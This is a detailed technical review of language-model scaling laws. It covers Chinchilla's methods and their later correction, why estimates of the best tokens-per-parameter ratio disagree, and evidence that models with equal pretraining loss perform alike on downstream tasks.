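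The points with the lowest loss for their compute all came from the last 15 percent of a run. This is because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced it tenfold over the planned length of each run, and a model does not get the full benefit until the reduction is nearly complete. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run clearly raises the final loss.

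The second method fixes the compute budget and varies the model size. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and gave each as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, the final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of N. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law through the nine lowest points, which gave a = 0.49. They repeated the procedure with four budgets on other training text and got 0.50 for the web collection C4 and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

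For the third method, they fitted the additive formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculated a from the fitted exponents. They minimised the errors in the logarithm of the loss, measured with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. The fitting error can have several local minima, so they started the optimiser from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best fit, which gave a = 0.46.

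| Method | a, with 80% interval | b | Tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Parabolas at fixed compute | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 25 |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 61 |

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent a at 0.73, which would put most of any extra compute into parameters. The exponents from the three methods look similar, but the third method gives well over twice as many tokens for a model of this size. Small differences in an exponent lead to large differences in predictions over a long extrapolation, and Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest budget used for the parabolas.

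### Training Chinchilla to test the prediction

The estimates put the best size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size or less. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, at the top of that range. It had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile that they tested, and it did better on most tasks:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
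|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completions | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA, common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

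The MMLU and TriviaQA prompts included five worked examples. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored higher in 51 subjects and lower in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It also scored lower on four BIG-bench tasks. The gains were largest on tests of knowledge and reading, and small on some common-sense tests.

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than its number of tokens per parameter. It also used a newer optimiser, kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the optimiser and precision changes on a 680-million-parameter model, the loss clearly fell, so some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher did not come from the ratio. Cost also limited the test to one pair of large models. In a smaller test at 10²¹ operations, with fewer differences between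 the models, one with 2.8 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, the size that Kaplan and colleagues' formula recommends.

Chinchilla's success is strong evidence that one token per parameter is too few, but weak evidence that 20 is optimal. According to the refit, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, on about 60 tokens per parameter, would have had a loss only about 0.003 above the optimum.

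Soon after Chinchilla, Google released PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 768 billion tokens, using about five times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that their methods predict a better result for such a model than for Chinchilla, even with too few tokens per parameter, and PaLM did outperform Chinchilla on a range of tasks. For PaLM's compute budget, they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The refit gives 153 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens.

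### The error in the parametric fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method estimated a smaller optimal model size than the other two. They attributed this to a slight bend in the relation between compute and the best model size, combined with the Huber loss, which gave less weight to the small runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found a different cause.

They reconstructed the runs from a figure that showed each one as a coloured dot. The dot's position showed the model's size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. The image file stored exact positions and colours, but the colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01.

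The published formula fitted these runs badly for two reasons. The first was that the paper rounded its constants. It gave β as 0.28, while comments in its source files had 0.2849. For a run with 100 billion tokens, that difference alone makes the data term 13 percent too large. At Gopher's budget, rounding the constants raises the recommended ratio from 59 tokens per parameter to 93.

The second reason was that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser treated further improvements as negligible. The lead authors confirmed this explanation.

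Early stopping also explains a suspiciously narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which they found by refitting the formula to many random samples of their runs. In each refit, the optimiser barely moved from its starting point, so the answers were nearly identical. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs and got an interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published interval would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

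Running the optimiser until it converged raised a from 0.454 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. The new value is consistent with the other two methods. The implied ratio fell from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, or to 25.6 when the five excluded runs were included. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports an independent refit of the same 240 runs that gave almost identical constants.

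The correction matters beyond Chinchilla because the parametric formula is the only one of the three methods that predicts loss for any N and D. In a summary of their work, Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on the faulty constants, including some on balancing training costs against running costs and some of Epoch AI's own research.

### What remains uncertain

The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues still gives a wide interval for very large models, from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations or more. It is unclear from the data whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute, because the difference between α and β is smaller than the standard error of either. Based on the refit's exponents, using 16 tokens per parameter when the true optimum is 4 would waste about 16 percent of the compute budget.

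Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper do not match the listed architectures, so they tested whether these mistakes could have produced the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A standard formula gives a different count for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. A variant of the formula with more attention parameters matches the published counts for 44 of the 50. The best ratio stayed near 20 with all three sets of counts. With the standard formula's counts, it was also slightly steadier, falling by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 1.2.

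They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways:

- Multiplying every count by a constant changes the ratio by about the same factor in the opposite direction, but does not make it depend more on compute.
- Adding a constant to every count changes small models proportionally more than large ones. This changes the fitted α, so the best ratio rises or falls with compute. Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters moved α between 0.20 and 0.48.
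- Exaggerating the differences between small and large models lowers α and makes the best ratio fall with compute. Shrinking the differences does the reverse.
- Random errors mostly widen the uncertainty, and large ones also raise the estimated ratio.

The study suggests that miscounted parameters are unlikely to explain the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and it shows which counting mistakes would matter most. Leaving out the embeddings is close to subtracting a constant from the parameter count, although larger models have larger embeddings. The study reuses Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, so it cannot show whether other data or training settings would change the ratio.

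The parabola method is the most widely used of the three, at Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among others. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it can be wrong even on data without noise. Unless α equals β, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, so the fitted parabola's lowest point is slightly off. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, this shifts the estimate by at most a few percent. A larger error arises when the tested sizes are not centred on the true optimum, especially if they drift further from it as the budget grows, because the drift also distorts the exponent.

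Czech and colleagues recovered data from the runs that Meta used to plan its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared the two methods. At that model's compute budget, fitting parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than the parametric fit did. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about 1.4 million dollars. Most of the disagreement disappeared when they removed the off-centre and nearly flat loss curves.

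Parametric fits can be ambiguous even when the optimiser works properly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) made a standard fit to each of four sets of runs, including the runs recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, at 20 tokens per parameter. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread came from imperfect optimisation, but on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. These factors describe uncertainty in the predicted loss, not in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. An error in that ratio has a limited effect on loss because the optimum is flat.

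Czech and colleagues propose a more reliable way to do the fit. Once α and β are chosen, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B directly, so the optimiser searches over two numbers instead of five. This prevents the optimiser from stopping too early, as it did in the original fit, but the estimates are still limited by the information in the runs.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* drops the additive formula and fits a small neural network to the recovered runs. The network predicted held-out losses with almost half the squared error of the additive law, and it gave a = 0.48 and b = 0.50, again close to equal growth. The near-equal exponents therefore do not depend on the additive formula, at least for this set of runs.

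## Why estimates of the best ratio disagree

For training budgets equal to Chinchilla's or larger, published formulas give compute-optimal ratios from less than one to several hundred tokens per parameter. Most of the spread comes from differences in how researchers counted parameters, tuned their small models and fitted their curves. Some comes from differences in the training text and the tokenizer.

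Readers often cannot check which of these causes applies. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 19 came with analysis code, 23 did not describe how they optimised the fit, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or training operations.

### Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. If the best size grows as C^a, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^(1−2a). With a = 0.73, the best model for ten times as much compute has 5.4 times the parameters but is trained on only 1.9 times the tokens, so the ratio falls by almost two-thirds. With a = 0.50, the ratio stays the same. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 820 billion parameters and 120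 billion tokens, or 0.15 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not fitted to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations with over 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from settings close to Kaplan and colleagues' and corrected them one at a time, on two collections of web text:

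| Settings | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan et al. | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Last layer, warmup and tuning corrected, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 77 billion |

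(The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then lowered it with a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates.)

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each entry in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both the parameter count and the compute. In the reproduction, this omits about 90 percent of the smallest model but only 10 percent of the largest, so models appear to grow faster than they do. As a simplified example, suppose the best model size really grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, an exponent of 0.5. If the counted share of the model rises from a tenth to nine-tenths over that range, the counted size grows 90-fold and the counted compute 900-fold, which gives an apparent exponent of 0.66.

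Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. At low compute budgets, that is at least as many tokens as a small model should see in its whole run. Small models therefore did best with extra tokens to get them past the warmup. This inflated the best token count at low budgets, so the count appeared to grow too slowly as the budget increased, and the parameter exponent came out too high. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to each model's parameter count.

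The third cause is the tuning of batch size and learning rate. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for good values on models of up to 108 million parameters and extended the trend to larger ones. This brought the exponent to 0.50 without any learning-rate decay, so decay does not explain why the two famous exponents differ, although it does lower the loss.

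Porian and colleagues tuned each model on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. They think the effect is small. The untuned settings already suited long runs, which had enough steps, so tuning specifically for those runs would gain little. The tuned settings also gave nearly the same exponent on OpenWebText2, which they had not used for tuning.

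### How much of the gap comes from embeddings

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues counting only non-embedding parameters in models small enough for embeddings to be a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann and colleagues' study under those conditions, they got coefficients close to Kaplan and colleagues'. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, including the embeddings raised Pearce and Song's fitted α from 0.135 to 0.366. Since a = β/(α+β), this change alone would lower a from 0.73 to 0.50 if β is held at the refit's 0.3658.

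The two explanations overlap more than they appear to. Many models use the same matrix for the embedding table and the last layer, so leaving out the embeddings leaves out the last layer too. Porian and colleagues suspect that this is why Kaplan and colleagues omitted the last layer. Both studies also found that getting an exponent near 0.5 requires tuning but not learning-rate decay, although Pearce and Song's training runs used only about a thousandth of the compute.

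Porian and colleagues identified warmup as a cause of the gap, but Pearce and Song did not. Pearce and Song were also explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the original 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and again left the last layer out of the count, they got 0.72, close to the adjusted figure. In their runs, those two errors therefore account for the whole difference between 0.72 and 0.50. In the step-by-step corrections on RefinedWeb, fixing the count lowered the exponent by 0.13 and fixing the warmup lowered it by 0.10. Pearce and Song's simulation shows that miscounting could produce the gap by itself, but the experiments suggest that warmup also contributed.

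These errors all shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the choice of settings matters less. But the errors still distort recommendations for large models, because researchers extrapolate those recommendations from small models.

### The same runs under different formulas

Fitting different formulas to the same training runs can change the recommended ratio tenfold. Videau and colleagues found that, on the Farseer runs, the additive law gives a nearly constant best ratio, proportional to C^0.03, while their law with the exponent k gives a ratio that falls as C^−0.11.

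They checked this without assuming either law, by fitting smooth surfaces to the measured losses in two ways and finding the optimum for each compute budget on each surface. The best ratio fell as C^−0.14 with one surface and C^−0.15 with the other, or by about 28 percent for each tenfold increase in compute.

At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the law with k and the trends from the two surfaces give 20 to 40. Both figures are extrapolations, since that budget is almost 5,000 times the largest in the main Farseer grid, 4.1 × 10²¹ operations. If the law with k is correct, its published constants imply that training with 380 tokens per parameter would waste about 40 percent of the compute. The same constants give roughly 90 tokens per parameter at 10²¹ operations, so the best ratio in these runs starts well above 20 and falls towards it as compute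 grows.

Under the law with k, the best ratio can also rise with compute. On Videau and colleagues' own SK-Grid, the fitted α is larger than β, and the best ratio rises by about 18 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture, and add that how researchers set the learning rate and batch size can also shift the ratio.

Liu and Gore fix both exponents at 1/3, which makes the best ratio the same at every budget. Their formula also agrees well with the Farseer runs when the most undertrained runs are excluded. Estimates from smooth surfaces are better evidence about the trend within the measured range because they do not assume a form for the law, but they cannot show whether the trend continues for another three or four powers of ten.

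### How the choice of runs affects the ratio

Some sets of runs contain little information about the best ratio. Suppose that every model trains on k tokens per parameter (k is now a ratio, not Videau and colleagues' exponent) and that the two exponents are equal. The avoidable loss is then

A/N^α + B/(kN)^α = (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs determine only the sum in brackets, so many pairs of A and B fit them equally well. The best ratio depends on A and B separately, so these runs can't determine it. When the exponents are only nearly equal, many pairs still fit almost equally well.

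*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) derives a test of whether a planned set of ratios is varied enough to separate A from B. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. Most of the failures were mild, meaning that the split between size and data is weakly determined but the fit can still be useful. Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97.3 percent of comparisons, designs that varied size and data independently of each other predicted held-out losses better than designs with fixed ratios.

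The MiniCPM developers found a higher best ratio of tokens to parameters than Hoffmann and colleagues did, and attributed the difference to later improvements in models and training. Porian and colleagues object that their own setup has most of those improvements and still gives nearly the same law as Hoffmann and colleagues'. The MiniCPM fit used six ratios, all between 10 and 60, and is one of the 13 designs that failed the test, which may help to explain its high estimate.

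The parabola method has a related difficulty, because the range of model sizes at each budget can be too wide or too narrow. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from Hoffmann and colleagues' published law and used parabolas to predict the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ operations. With sizes from half to twice the optimum, the prediction was 0.3 percent too low. With sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, it was 5.1 percent too low, and the error grew to 23 percent when one exponent was three times the other. A narrow range avoids most of this bias, but centring it badly does more harm, because few of the models are then near the true optimum.

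The errors can be much larger on real runs. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, Czech and colleagues estimated that following the parabola fits at Chinchilla's compute budget would waste 37.9 percent of the compute, assuming the direct fit is correct. After they filtered out unsuitable points and curves, the estimate fell to 12.5 percent.

### Batch size and tuning

The standard laws leave out batch size altogether, although the same number of tokens can mean many small updates or a few large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues reported only that they chose batch sizes by well-tested rules of thumb. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits D into the batch size M and the number of steps K:

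L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + F/K^γ, with D = M × K.

For any D, some batch size minimises the last two terms. Substituting it gives back an additive law in N and D, with a data exponent of βγ/(β+γ). Schaipp fitted the new law to a public set of runs with varied learning rates and batch sizes. The fit gave a best batch size proportional to D^0.566, almost the same as the D^0.571 that other researchers had measured directly from those runs.

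It did much worse on the ratio of tokens to parameters. A direct additive fit to the runs with the best batch sizes implies a = 0.67, so ten times as much compute would cut the best ratio by more than half. The law with the batch-size term implies a = 0.37, so the same increase in compute would raise the ratio by almost 80 percent. This law also gives an irreducible loss of zero, which cannot be right for natural language. Schaipp cautions that the new law is not the most reliable tool for choosing N and D. The study is better evidence of how much the choice of formula can change the estimated ratio than of any particular ratio.

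Poor training settings can hide a scaling law entirely. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each scale, they kept the best of a varying number of configurations, where a configuration is one choice of learning rate and other settings:

| Configurations tried per scale | Result |
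|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that predicts larger models poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one such configuration 28 percent of the time for the smaller model and 73 percent of the time for the larger. Even this threshold is coarse, since 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token at four or five characters per token. According to the refit, training models this small at twice the best ratio, with compute fixed, raises their loss by only about 0.01 to 0.04 nats.

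The direction of the bias depends on which runs are most affected. If all small models have losses that are too high, size appears to help more than it does, so the fitted α rises and a falls. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the oversized batch hurt short runs the most. This favoured smaller models trained for more steps at low budgets, which raised a.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters, with and without the embeddings, the last layer and the compute used by attention, and found that the choice had little effect on how well the law fit and predicted losses. This finding and Pearce and Song's can both hold, because Pearce and Song looked at the best model size for a given compute budget, which depends directly on α. A different count can change α while the losses stay well fitted, as happened when Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to every count.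 Someone who wants the best ratio therefore still needs to count parameters carefully.

The two groups' results on learning-rate decay are also compatible. Porian and colleagues recovered the exponent of 0.50 without decay, while Lourie and colleagues found that decay reduced the squared error of predictions for the largest models by 98 percent.

### Data quality

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that better text favours larger models. It found an exponent close to Hoffmann and colleagues' on its main dataset, but a = 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which it considered higher quality. At that exponent, the best ratio falls by about 30 percent for each tenfold increase in compute.

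Porian and colleagues got only 0.52 on the same dataset, OpenWebText2, and suggest a different explanation. The dataset has about 30 billion tokens, so DeepSeek's larger runs probably repeated some of them. A model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, which makes extra parameters the better use of compute. No one has yet tested this explanation directly.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives further evidence that data quality does not strongly affect the best ratio. It compared several methods of selecting training text from two large web collections. For every method, the best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, within the uncertainty, and showed no clear trend with compute.

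Under the additive law, better text can lower the best ratio or leave it unchanged. If better text reduces B by 10 percent and changes nothing else, the refit's exponents imply a best ratio about 26 percent lower. If it reduces A and B by the same factor, the loss falls but the best ratio stays the same. Comparing the losses from two datasets is therefore not enough to tell which one needs the larger model.

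### Measuring data in bytes

The tokenizer changes the best ratio more predictably. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with an architecture that groups bytes into units of adjustable average length, from 1 to 12 bytes. This let them vary token length without changing the vocabulary, and therefore the number of parameters. Another 320 models used ordinary tokenizers or single characters.

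At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the lowest loss came at about 60 bytes of text per parameter, whatever the length of the units. In tokens, the same optimum looks very different:

| Average bytes per token | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 4.57 (Llama 3 tokenizer, English) | 13 |
| 12 | 5 |

Longer tokens reduce the compute needed per byte, because the model takes fewer steps to read the same text. If tokens are twice as long, the same compute allows twice the product of parameters and bytes. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that it is best to increase parameters and bytes almost equally, to about 1.4 times as many of each. Bytes per parameter then stay nearly constant, while tokens per parameter fall by about half. The researchers recommend keeping bytes per parameter the same when switching tokenizers.

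The exact figure of 60 is less certain than the finding that it is stable. All the runs used the same learning rate and batch size in bytes, even though the work on tuning shows that the best settings change with scale. The parameter count also leaves out the embeddings and the parts of the model that convert bytes to units and back.

### The range the evidence supports

Estimates are best supported for dense transformers trained for roughly one pass over general web text, with an ordinary tokenizer and reasonable tuning at each size. For budgets up to about 10²² operations, most estimates for such models are between 10 and 25 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs give about 20, while Porian and colleagues' tuned runs give 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. Limisiewicz and colleagues' estimate of 13 and the data-selection study's estimate of 10 to 12 are at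 the lower end. The clear exception is the Farseer grid, which gives roughly 90 at 10²¹ operations under the law with k.

Choosing a ratio of 20 is fairly safe within that range. On the refit's loss curve, this choice would waste about 4 percent of the compute if the best ratio were 10 or 40, and a little under 20 percent if it were 90.

Above 10²⁴ operations, the evidence does not show whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute. If the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at 10²² operations, the falling trend fitted to the Farseer runs gives about 7 when extrapolated to 10²⁶, and the rising trend fitted to SK-Grid gives about 39. This range is close to the interval of 4 to 40 that Besiroglu and colleagues found from statistical error alone.

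None of these ratios should carry over to models trained on several kinds of data. In fits that Czech and colleagues list, β is 1.56 times α for interleaved audio and text, and 1.91 times α for a multimodal mixture-of-experts model. At these values, the best ratio falls 40 to 50 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so a ratio measured in small experiments would be badly wrong for a large model.

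## The evidence that models with equal loss perform alike

The refitted scaling law implies that a 13-billion-parameter model could match Gopher's loss, although the small model's loss is limited mainly by its parameters and Gopher's by its training tokens. The equal-loss claim is that models with the same pretraining loss perform about equally on downstream tasks, however many parameters and training tokens they have.

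### What the claim predicts

The claim covers models that share their training text, tokenizer and architecture, and differ only in the number of parameters and training tokens. For each task, it amounts to

score(N, D) ≈ f(L(N, D)),

where f is one function for models of every size. Different tasks can have different functions, and f does not have to be a straight line. Once the loss is known, knowing N or D as well should not improve a prediction of the score.

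To test whether models with equal loss perform alike, researchers save checkpoints from models of several sizes and plot each checkpoint's task score against its loss, which gives one curve per model. The curves lie on top of one another if the claim is right, and otherwise separate by size, for example with the larger model scoring higher at every loss. A smooth curve for each model is not enough evidence, because scores tend to rise during training whatever they are plotted against.

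The definition of loss does not guarantee that models with equal loss perform alike, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons they might not. First, a model's answer to a question depends on its loss on that answer, while the pretraining loss is an average over every kind of document. Suppose the text is half fiction and half science. One model could have a loss of 2.2 on the fiction and 1.8 on the science, and another the reverse. Both would average 2.0, but the first would probably do better on a science exam. Second, a question may resemble nothing in the training text, and a model's size could affect how well it handles unfamiliar material.

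### OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

Xia and colleagues tested whether models with equal loss perform alike, using checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models used the same tokenizer and training text but different batch sizes. By the end of training, the smallest model had processed 2,400 tokens per parameter, and the largest had processed fewer than two.

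Xia and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored the models by comparing the length-adjusted likelihoods of the answer choices. When they plotted average accuracy against validation perplexity, the curves for the different model sizes largely overlapped.

They also plotted the same scores against other measures of training, and there the sizes separated:

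| Models compared at equal | Result |
|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | Similar accuracy at all sizes |
| Training compute | Smaller models more accurate, except the 125-million-parameter one |
| Training tokens | Larger models more accurate |
| Training steps | Larger models more accurate |

This comparison is better evidence than the overlap alone because it rules out the possibility that the scores were too coarse to show differences between model sizes.

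Large models could do better on some of the 74 tasks and worse on others, and the differences could cancel out in the average. Xia and colleagues also looked at 18 of the tasks individually. Accuracy fluctuated much more from checkpoint to checkpoint, but its relationship to perplexity was still similar across model sizes. They tested only multiple-choice questions, where the scoring is closest to the pretraining objective, and left written answers to future work.

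### Three long training runs and 28 short ones

Du and colleagues included written answers and trained their own models, which let them control the data. The training text was English and Chinese in a ratio of four to one, and 93.4 percent of it was never repeated. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. By the end of training, the models had processed about 2,000, 500 and 78 tokens per parameter, respectively.

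Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve tasks, six in each language. When they plotted scores against training loss, the points from the three models fell along one curve on every task. On TriviaQA, for example, the plot showed no visible difference between two of the models at a loss of about 2.0. When they plotted scores against training compute instead, each model's points formed a separate curve on most tasks.

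The next table gives two correlations between score and training loss, calculated over the checkpoints of all three models together. The Spearman correlation measures how consistently a lower loss goes with a higher score, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. A value of −1 is perfect for either.

| Task | Questions | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
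| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11,313 | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completions | 10,042 | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE, reading comprehension | 4,934 | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 1,267 | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| NLPCC-KBQA, factual questions in Chinese | 10,613 | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| ClozeT, common sense in Chinese | 938 | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| C3, reading comprehension in Chinese | 3,816 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
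| CLUEWSC, pronouns in Chinese | 508 | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 14,042 | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval, exam questions in Chinese | 1,346 | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K, mathematics word problems | 1,319 | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K translated into Chinese | 1,212 | −0.948 | −0.829 |

The correlations are weaker for the exams and generally for the mathematics problems, because scores on these tasks stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The curve of score against loss therefore bends, but it is the same for all three model sizes.

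This experiment compares models at different stages of training, which is a weakness. A large model reaches a small model's final loss early in its own run, while its learning rate is still high. To address this, Du and colleagues trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted each model's learning-rate schedule to the length of its run and used only the final checkpoints in the main comparison.

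Some of these runs reach a similar loss with very different model sizes and amounts of training data. By the refitted law, a 300-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens (about 1,700 per parameter) and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 33 billion (33 per parameter) would both have a loss of about 2.47. This is a rough estimate, since the law was fitted to models that used different training text and a different tokenizer.

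The final scores again largely fell on one curve for each task. But all 28 models were close to chance on the exams and mathematics problems, so this experiment tests the claim on only eight of the twelve tasks.

### LLaMA and Pythia

Du and colleagues then checked two families of models that other groups had trained. For Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, they read the losses, and the scores on six question-answering and common-sense tasks, from the plots in Meta's paper. Most points from the four model sizes fell on the same trend of score against loss.

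The exception was the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss when that loss was above 1.8. Its loss was that high only during the first 10 percent of its training tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed the curves before plotting them, which would distort early points the most.

That explanation depends on which curve Meta smoothed. Smoothing a rising score makes the plotted score too low, so the model would look worse than it was. Smoothing a falling loss makes the plotted loss too high, so the model would look better than others at the same plotted loss. Only smoothing the score would explain the exception, where the model looked worse. Meta did not release the intermediate checkpoints, so Du and colleagues could not tell whether the model really was worse at that stage.

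Pythia allows a cleaner check because its checkpoints are public. Du and colleagues measured the checkpoints' losses on the Pile and used their published scores on six tasks, including LAMBADA, PIQA and both parts of ARC. For each task, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss.

### Repeated and paraphrased training text

All of these experiments trained models mostly on fresh text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied training after fresh text runs out. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens. They then trained some models on the same text again, for up to 64 passes in total, and others on paraphrases of it. A small language model wrote the paraphrases by turning documents into questions, tables, FAQs or mathematics problems.

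These runs are a useful test because they can reach the same loss in more ways than the earlier ones. A model trained for dozens of passes over a small collection of documents might have memorised much of it, and its abilities might differ from those of a model trained for one pass over more text.

They scored the models by accuracy on five tasks, including HellaSwag, RACE and LAMBADA, and by bits per byte of the correct answer on harder tasks, such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. When plotted against validation loss, the runs with repeated text and those with paraphrases fell on a single curve for each measure, and also for each task separately.

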